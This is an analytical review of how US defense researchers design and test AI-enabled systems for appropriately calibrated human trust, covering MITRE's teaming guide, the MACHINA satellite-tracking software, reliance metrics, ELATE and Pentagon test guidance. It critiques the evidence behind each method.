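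*Human Machine Teaming Elements of AI-enabled Course of Action Wargaming* (Dominguez, McDermott and Brown, 2020) describes interviews with six wargaming experts, all instructors at Army leadership schools. The team interviewed them online in pairs, in three two-hour sessions. One researcher asked the questions and two took notes. The questions came from a modified Knowledge Audit and included which part of wargaming was hardest and when a wargame had gone well or badly. The team also asked the experts to describe the best system they could imagine.

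In one departure from the guide, the team drew its own themes from the interviews, such as seeing friendly and enemy actions over time, rather than starting with the guide's themes. One expert said that visualizing several possible enemy plans was a challenge. From this the team wrote a story in which a division plans officer wants to see the different ways the enemy can react, to decide on counteractions. In another story, the officer wants to know how likely an enemy plan is, to decide how much time to spend preparing for it.

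Six experts is above the guide's minimum for a single role. But people interviewed in pairs influence each other, so the sessions provided fewer than six independent accounts. The questions also presupposed that the solution would involve AI. One was how "intelligent assistance" might improve the information available before the analysis. Interviews like these can help a team decide what an AI tool should do, but they are not a good way to find out whether a better map or a larger staff would help more.

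The project used the Scaled Agile Framework, a system for coordinating many software teams. It divides work into large "epics", which teams break down into features and build in fixed periods. Dominguez and colleagues used the interview themes to identify epics. The engineers and the researchers who dealt with users were to check the features against the guide's design-process advice before the developers planned their next period. This addressed MITRE's original complaint that research never reached the people building systems, because the developers received the interview findings in the form they were already using.

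In October 2020, the Recommender was still a prototype. The team had not yet turned its user stories into designs, and it planned to evaluate a working version with the heuristic evaluation and several measures of trust.

MITRE researchers also combined the guide's approach with research on displays for multi-domain command and control, which means directing air, land, sea, space and cyber operations together. There were few existing systems to study. The researchers interviewed command-and-control operators, coded the notes, wrote user stories and drew annotated mock-ups of a shared picture of the battlefield, including its layers and content. They revised the mock-ups after hearing from operators. This work contributed to a software prototype and an environment that MITRE used to explore such concepts from fiscal year 2019. Operators' reactions to the mock-ups helped the researchers check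 what they had heard in interviews, but did not show that the display helped anyone command a real operation.

MITRE later recommended the method more widely in the DARPA toolkit, where Dominguez and colleagues included the Knowledge Audit, the writing of teaming requirements and the heuristic evaluation among the standard methods. The toolkit's case study is Hallmark, a DARPA program on command and control in space that began working with MITRE in 2015, three years before the guide came out. Hallmark relied mainly on evaluating tools with operational teams. Its developers liked it when evaluators sorted user stories by tool, which is modest evidence that the format is useful to developers but does not show that Hallmark was designed with the guide.

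### MACHINA, a system that went into service

The clearest example of a team outside MITRE using the method comes from work on MACHINA, Space Force software that schedules a worldwide network of telescopes to track satellites and other objects in orbit. An operator gives it an objective, such as keeping track of a certain satellite, and it works out which telescopes should look where and when. *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing* (Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues, 2024) reports the team's use of the Knowledge Audit while MACHINA was in beta development. Militello, a co-author, had helped create the original version of the audit.

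The researchers held 60-minute interviews with three groups: people who tested new features for the developers, members of a squadron that watches for threats, and operators of an older telescope network. The paper reports eight interviewees in its text but seven in its table. In either case, only one person, with 40 years of experience, represented the older network, while the guide recommends at least three people per role.

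At least two of the three researchers independently read the notes from each interview. All three then categorized the results by how they related to trust and met to resolve disagreements. This is more checking than the guide's method requires, but Fitzgerald and colleagues do not report how often they agreed before the meetings.

The researchers identified 22 "cognitive requirements", meaning mental tasks or challenges that people and the software have to manage together. One interviewee wanted to preview a schedule because observations failed for reasons that users could not see. Another pointed out that the existing system would make errors if two objects swapped places between observations. Interviewees also insisted on setting priorities themselves, since they might know about political events or a change in the commander's intentions that were not in MACHINA's data. Some interviewees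 had already used MACHINA, so they could describe problems with it as well as what they wanted from a hypothetical system.

Four members of the squadron drew the display they wanted on a whiteboard. It had a timeline that operators could scroll back to see past observations and forward to see planned ones. Successful observations were green and missed ones were red. They also wanted alerts for missed observations of critical objects, because most misses are routine and can wait for the next scheduled attempt.

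MACHINA was in service by 2025. Harris, Cabello and colleagues call it an operational system in *Decisive Mission Analysis Capability*, and they tested the same software that its live deployments use. Space Systems Command has described a phased effort with the MACHINA program to improve how a Space Force cell assigns work to commercial sensors. None of the other projects here had clearly moved beyond a prototype.

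It is unclear whether the interviews improved MACHINA. The Space Force had a working prototype before the study, and there is no public account of which of the 22 requirements the developers adopted. Harris and colleagues tested the software on a simulated anti-satellite missile launch and confirmed that it could redirect sensors in response, but found weaknesses in its mission planning. They measured object detection, orbit estimation and sensor scheduling, but not what operators understood or how good their decisions were.

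No published study appears to compare a system designed with MITRE's method to one designed without it. A small comparison would be fairly easy to run for MACHINA. Researchers could give some operators the squadron's timeline and others the ordinary schedule, then count how many critical missed observations each group noticed in time to assign another telescope.

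## Measuring trust and testing for it in defense systems

Comparing two MACHINA displays would show what operators do with the software, but researchers would also need to measure trust to find out why. MITRE's McDermott and ten Brink published practical guidance on evaluating calibrated trust in 2019, a year after the guide. Dominguez and colleagues summarized MITRE's approach in 2020, when they planned to use it on the Army's wargaming tool. It has four parts:

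| Part | What testers want to know | How they find out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Does the operator have confidence in the system? | Mainly questionnaires | "I have confidence in the advice given by the [system]" |
| Understanding | Does the operator know when it works well and badly? | Structured interview | In which situations does its performance get worse, and in which does it excel? |
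| Intent | How does the operator plan to use it? | Self-report, especially for early mock-ups | How often the operator intends to monitor the system |
| Reliance | What does the operator actually do? | Observing people use a working prototype | How often the operator accepts its output, and how often that is the right choice |

Understanding is the easiest of the first three to check against the facts. If an operator says that a targeting system performs poorly over water, testers can compare this with the system's record. They need to know where the system performs poorly, and the interviews that McDermott and colleagues recommend in the guide can help them find out. For instance, if an expert mentions a canyon where communications fail, that canyon would be a good place to run a test.

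Questionnaires are easy to administer, but their scores are hard to interpret. Nobody can say whether an average trust score of 5.5 out of 7 is too high or too low for a system that is 93% accurate, because the two scales have no common unit. The wording or layout of a questionnaire can also distort the answers. *Positive bias in the trust in automated systems survey* (2019) raised this concern about a popular questionnaire that researchers had used unaltered in at least 100 reports. A constant upward bias would do little harm when comparing two designs, as long as both groups filled in the same form. It would matter much more if a program office took a high score to mean that its operators were ready.

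Operators' intent to rely on a system is useful mainly because testers can ask about it before the system works, though busy operators may not act on it. Testers can observe actual reliance only with a working prototype, when changing the design usually costs more.

### Two operators who accept 80 recommendations

Reliance has two measures, frequency and accuracy, and the first can be very misleading without the second. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Two operators each accept 80 of them:

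| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 80 | 64 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 0 | 16 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 0 | 16 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 20 | 4 |
| Appropriate choices | 100 | 68 |

A usage log that recorded only acceptances would show no difference between the two operators. Both accept recommendations exactly as often as the system is right. But operator B accepts 80% of the right recommendations and 80% of the wrong ones, so B's choices are unrelated to whether the system is right. In Lee and See's terms, B's trust has no resolution. Someone who accepted 80% of the recommendations at random would do equally well on average.

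Operator B would have made 80 appropriate choices by accepting everything, but blind acceptance could still be the worse policy, because this count treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. B wrongly accepts 16 recommendations and wrongly rejects another 16, while someone who accepts everything makes 20 wrong acceptances and no wrong rejections. If a wrong acceptance does *c* times as much harm as a wrong rejection, B does less harm when 16*c* + 16 < 20*c*, or *c* > 4, which could easily be the case for a system that identifies targets. Testers therefore need to report the two kinds of mistake separately, and someone who knows the mission has to decide how to weigh them.

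Operator A's perfect score is also ambiguous, because A might understand the system very well or might distrust it completely and work out every answer independently. Working independently would fail as soon as A ran out of time. Testers could distinguish the two explanations by asking A about the system's weaknesses and recording how long each decision took. They could also ask B about the weaknesses. If B can describe them but accepts bad recommendations anyway, the cause may be workload, and a better explanation of the system's limits probably won't help.

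Accurate systems are harder to test in this way because they make few mistakes. The targeting system in the guide's example is 98% accurate in dry weather and 93% accurate in rain. To see how an operator handles 20 errors, testers would need about 1,000 recommendations in dry weather or 286 in rain. They could add errors deliberately, much as Cohen and colleagues chose puzzles on which their AI was often wrong, but operators would then experience a less reliable system than the real one and might learn to trust it less than they should.

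### ELATE's questions from real incidents

At MITRE, Dorton and Stanley started instead from cases in which people had gained or lost trust in AI at work. In 2023 they turned these cases into ELATE, a list of questions for developers, which they revised in April 2024. ELATE does not measure trust. For that, they refer readers to other work, including McDermott and ten Brink's paper. They do not cite the 2018 guide.

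Dorton and Stanley mainly criticize guidance that consists of principles. Many frameworks for ethical, responsible or trustworthy AI overlap, and Dorton and Stanley think they are often too abstract to use. They ask what a software team would do differently if told to "make sure the AI is fair and governable". The 2018 guide mostly avoids this problem because its requirements usually name something the automation has to show or do.

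ELATE draws on 67 cases:

- Eight came from new interviews with AI users, four in national security, three in aviation and one in healthcare. Each interview lasted about 30 to 45 minutes and covered a single incident.
- Another 29 came from earlier publications that used nearly the same interview method.
- The remaining 30 came from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of cases in which AI systems harmed people.

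For each case, the researchers looked for whatever had changed someone's trust and asked whether the developers could have done anything about it. This produced 101 items, which they merged into 53 under eight headings, such as user requirements, error handling and maintenance after deployment.

One interviewee described a new version of a tool that no longer displayed the raw data. Users were angry because they had relied on small signals in the data to notice what the AI was missing. Dorton and Stanley wrote two questions from this, about which raw data users might need to check the AI's output and how to keep that data available without always displaying it. The guide already requires that users be able to view information sources, but this case gives a developer a much better idea of why they might want to. Unlike the participants in Mishra and colleagues' experiment, these users had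 learned from experience what to look for.

The cases are biased because people are much more likely to report losing trust than having too much of it. An operator who trusts a system too much may not find out until something goes wrong, if at all. When selecting cases from the database, Dorton and Stanley required an identifiable person or group that had lost trust in an identifiable system. They made an exception for a driver who had expressed great trust in an autonomous vehicle before dying in a crash. That case is probably the clearest example of overtrust among the database cases.

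Losing trust can also be the correct response to a bad system. Dorton and Stanley wrote their questions to help developers prevent losses of trust and encourage gains, so a careless team could use the list just to make people trust its product more. The researchers recognize that too much trust is harmful, and some of their questions would help address it, such as how users will learn the limits of the AI's outputs. A team would still have to decide in each case whether the person's change in trust was justified.

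Dorton and Stanley also acknowledge that two researchers agreed on the items through discussion, without coding the cases independently. They therefore make no claims about which problems are most common, but they do suggest that merging 48 duplicates is a sign that the list is fairly complete. This is weak evidence, because duplicates mostly show that the existing cases overlap. The number of new items from each additional group of cases would be more informative.

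By default, developers and some users would go through ELATE one heading at a time, in 30- to 60-minute sessions at the start or end of a programming cycle. They would write down how each item applies to their system and how they will know they have dealt with it. Dorton and Stanley chose this procedure because it was simple, and say more research is needed on how to use ELATE effectively. They worry that developers could dismiss good questions as irrelevant or answer them superficially. ELATE also gives no specific advice on how to fix the problems a team finds.

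### Test guidance from the Pentagon

Under ELATE, developers decide when they have dealt with a problem. In defense programs, government testers also help decide. MITRE researchers argued in 2024 that these testers should assess teaming during developmental testing, when a program can still fix problems by changing the design. The researchers also pointed out that people are often right to distrust a system that works badly with them.

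In May 2024, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office, announced test guidance in four areas: AI models, human-systems integration, systems integration and operational testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) summarizes this guidance for government test teams. The human-systems integration part covers 13 concepts, several of which are close to MITRE's measures of trust. Testers should find out whether users can predict what the system will do and whether they know its limitations. Together, these are much the same as MITRE's "understanding". Testers should also measure trust across operational conditions and compare it with the system's performance.

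CDAO advises testers to assess training on representative troops, not on engineers, contractors or "golden" crews. Testers should use more than self-report to measure what users know about their surroundings, but should leave this out of the test strategy if nobody will fund it. CDAO found no ready-to-use measures for explanations of AI, and says that several other concepts need new survey scales.

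The guidebook's account of calibration could mislead testers, though. According to the Department of Defense, users' trust is properly calibrated when their reliance on a system matches its performance. A tester could reasonably take this to mean comparing two rates. Operator B would then pass, because B accepted 80% of the recommendations of a system that is right 80% of the time. If B was too trusting in rain and too suspicious in dry weather, comparing the rates separately for each condition would reveal the mistakes. If B's mistakes were spread evenly across conditions, only a comparison of individual decisions would reveal them.

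In its section on human-machine teaming, the guidebook says that metrics for the team, as opposed to its individual members, "are still evolving". It proposes measuring what the team members know about their situation, how they cooperate, and whether they have enough resources, including attention. In one example, a person and an AI-managed sensor search a large area together. Testers would need to know whether the two divide the area or share it, whether that changes during the mission, and which of them decides. A good result in one test would not be enough, because the team might not do as well under other conditions. Testers would also need to know whether the team had made its decisions for valid reasons.

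A simulation supports this caution. Singh (2025), in *A New Test Evaluation Regime Human AI Systems*, compared several ways of combining people and AI in a task involving improvised bombs. The arrangement, the environment and the interaction between them all significantly affected performance, so an arrangement that did well in one environment might do relatively badly in another. For some arrangements, relative performance changed greatly when the researchers enlarged the map but kept the density of bombs the same. Testers who assessed the AI alone would miss these effects, and testers who assessed the whole team on a single map might miss them too.

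The Defense Department's guidebook recommends three works on teaming metrics: a journal article by Wilkins and colleagues on metrics for human-machine teams, a National Academies report on human-AI teaming, and an article by Lyons and Wynne on evaluating teams through narratives. MITRE's 2018 teaming guide is not among them, though the guidebook does cite another MITRE report, *Systems Engineering Processes to Test AI Right* (2023).

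MITRE's guide also covers a wider range of systems than the Defense Department's guidebook, which is mainly about machine learning and treats software that follows human-written rules as "just software" for testing purposes. That makes sense for testing the software itself, because its behavior is usually easier to predict from its design. But programs that test for calibrated trust only in machine learning systems would miss over-reliance on older kinds of system, like the Royal Majesty's.

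### The Center for Calibrated Trust

In 2023, the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense established the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to develop methods for assuring that AI systems are trustworthy, with an emphasis on how people interact with autonomous systems.

An Army laboratory was assigned to develop standards for measuring calibrated trust in AI-enabled weapons. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues describe how the laboratory collected measures of trust from 114 soldiers during tabletop exercises, mock combat, simulations, demonstrations, training and engineering events. The soldiers were much closer to the intended users than the participants in most experiments on AI advice, and the range of settings was unusually wide.

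That range also makes the results harder to combine. If the 114 soldiers were spread evenly over the six kinds of event, there would be only 19 for each. Soldiers at a tabletop exercise can say what they believe and would do, but researchers cannot observe them relying on a system unless they have a working one. A survey given at all six kinds of event could still show whether soldiers understand the questions and which concerns recur. To show that the survey measures calibrated trust, researchers would have to compare the answers with how well the weapons performed and how the soldiers used them.

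CaTE has also produced a guidebook on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Mellinger, Brooks and colleagues (2025) wrote it at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. MITRE's measures of acceptance need some adaptation for these weapons. The user may have no individual recommendations to accept or reject, so the main act of reliance is deciding to activate the weapon in a particular place and situation. Testers could give commanders a series of scenarios, some suitable for the weapon and some not, and record how often they chose correctly. Each person would make far fewer decisions than with a recommendation tool, so testers would need more participants.

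### A checklist for trustworthiness

In September 2025, Pomales and Charnetzki, MITRE staff who support the Pentagon's developmental testing office, proposed a "trustworthiness metric" in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*. The metric assesses how a program develops its AI. A test lead works through checklists with the program manager and other experts, and the answers lead to recommendations for testing. The last assessment should take place before the program settles its test strategy.

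One checklist covers the detailed requirements and user stories that guide the developers. Its 14 items include whether the requirements specify how to log the system's activity, protect it from cyberattack and monitor the AI model's performance. If the program has defined the limits of its hardware, testers should test up to those limits. If it hasn't, they should test until the hardware fails and note what the failure implies for the hardware's use. This is sensible advice for testers new to AI and could help them find gaps early.

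Pomales and Charnetzki take their definition of trustworthiness from a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary. It is the degree to which people can expect an information system to preserve the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its information, along with individuals' privacy. This definition is about security, whereas Lacher's is about competence. A targeting system could protect its data perfectly and still miss many of its targets. The definition also doesn't describe the proposed metric very well, because the checklists cover much more than security.

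Neither the definition nor the checklists can show whether operators rely on the system appropriately. A program would get the same assessment even if one operator relied on its software appropriately and another did not. Some checklist items might improve reliance indirectly, such as involving end users in writing requirements, favoring AI models that people can interpret, and letting users give feedback on recommendations. But a team could satisfy the item on involving end users with a full set of the guide's interviews or, if the test lead was lenient, with one short meeting.

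In *Developing AI Trust*, Razin and Alexander (2024) had already warned testers against treating trust as a purely technical matter and drew attention to how people develop it. Pomales and Charnetzki quote a separate definition of trust as an attitude, so they know that it differs from what their metric measures. The metric would be less confusing if it were called something like "development practices score" and accompanied by measures of reliance.

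The proposal also needs evidence that following the checklists' development practices leads to better systems. In September 2025, Pomales and Charnetzki were still looking for partners to pilot their recommendations. Those pilots could record how often operators accept wrong outputs and reject right ones. If enough programs took part, researchers could check whether operators make fewer of these mistakes with systems from programs that score well on the checklists.
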